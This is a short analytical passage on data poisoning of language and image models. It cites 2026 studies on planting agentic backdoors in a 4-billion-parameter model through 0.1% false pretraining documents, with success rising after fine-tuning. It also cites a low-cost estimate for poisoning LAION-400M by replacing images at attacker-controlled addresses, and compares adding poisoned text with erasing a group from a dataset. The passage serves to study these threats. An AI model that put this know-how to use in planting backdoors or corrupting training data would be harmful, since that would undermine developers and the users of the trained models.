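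Further training can also make an attack more successful. In a single run reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), false documents made up 0.1% of the training data of a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack succeeded in 0.2% of cases after initial training and 22.5% after fine-tuning, counting a case as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) instead examines how a model's overall quality declines as the false share of its data grows. Planting a backdoor can therefore take a constant number of documents even if making the whole model worse takes a fixed share of the data.

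Corrupting a larger share may still be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The attack replaces images that the collection already lists, so developers download different images from the same web addresses. But the attacker can replace only images at addresses they control, so erasing a group would require control of every address that supplies one of its images.

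The number of documents an attack needs therefore stays constant when the adversary adds text, but not when the adversary erases a group. If the dataset grows from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and a group keeps its share, erasing it takes about 43 times as many removals. An adversary who could replace as much text as the 250 malicious documents contain could erase a group only if it made up at most 0.00016% of the larger dataset. An adversary who can only publish new documents cannot remove any of the group's genuine text.
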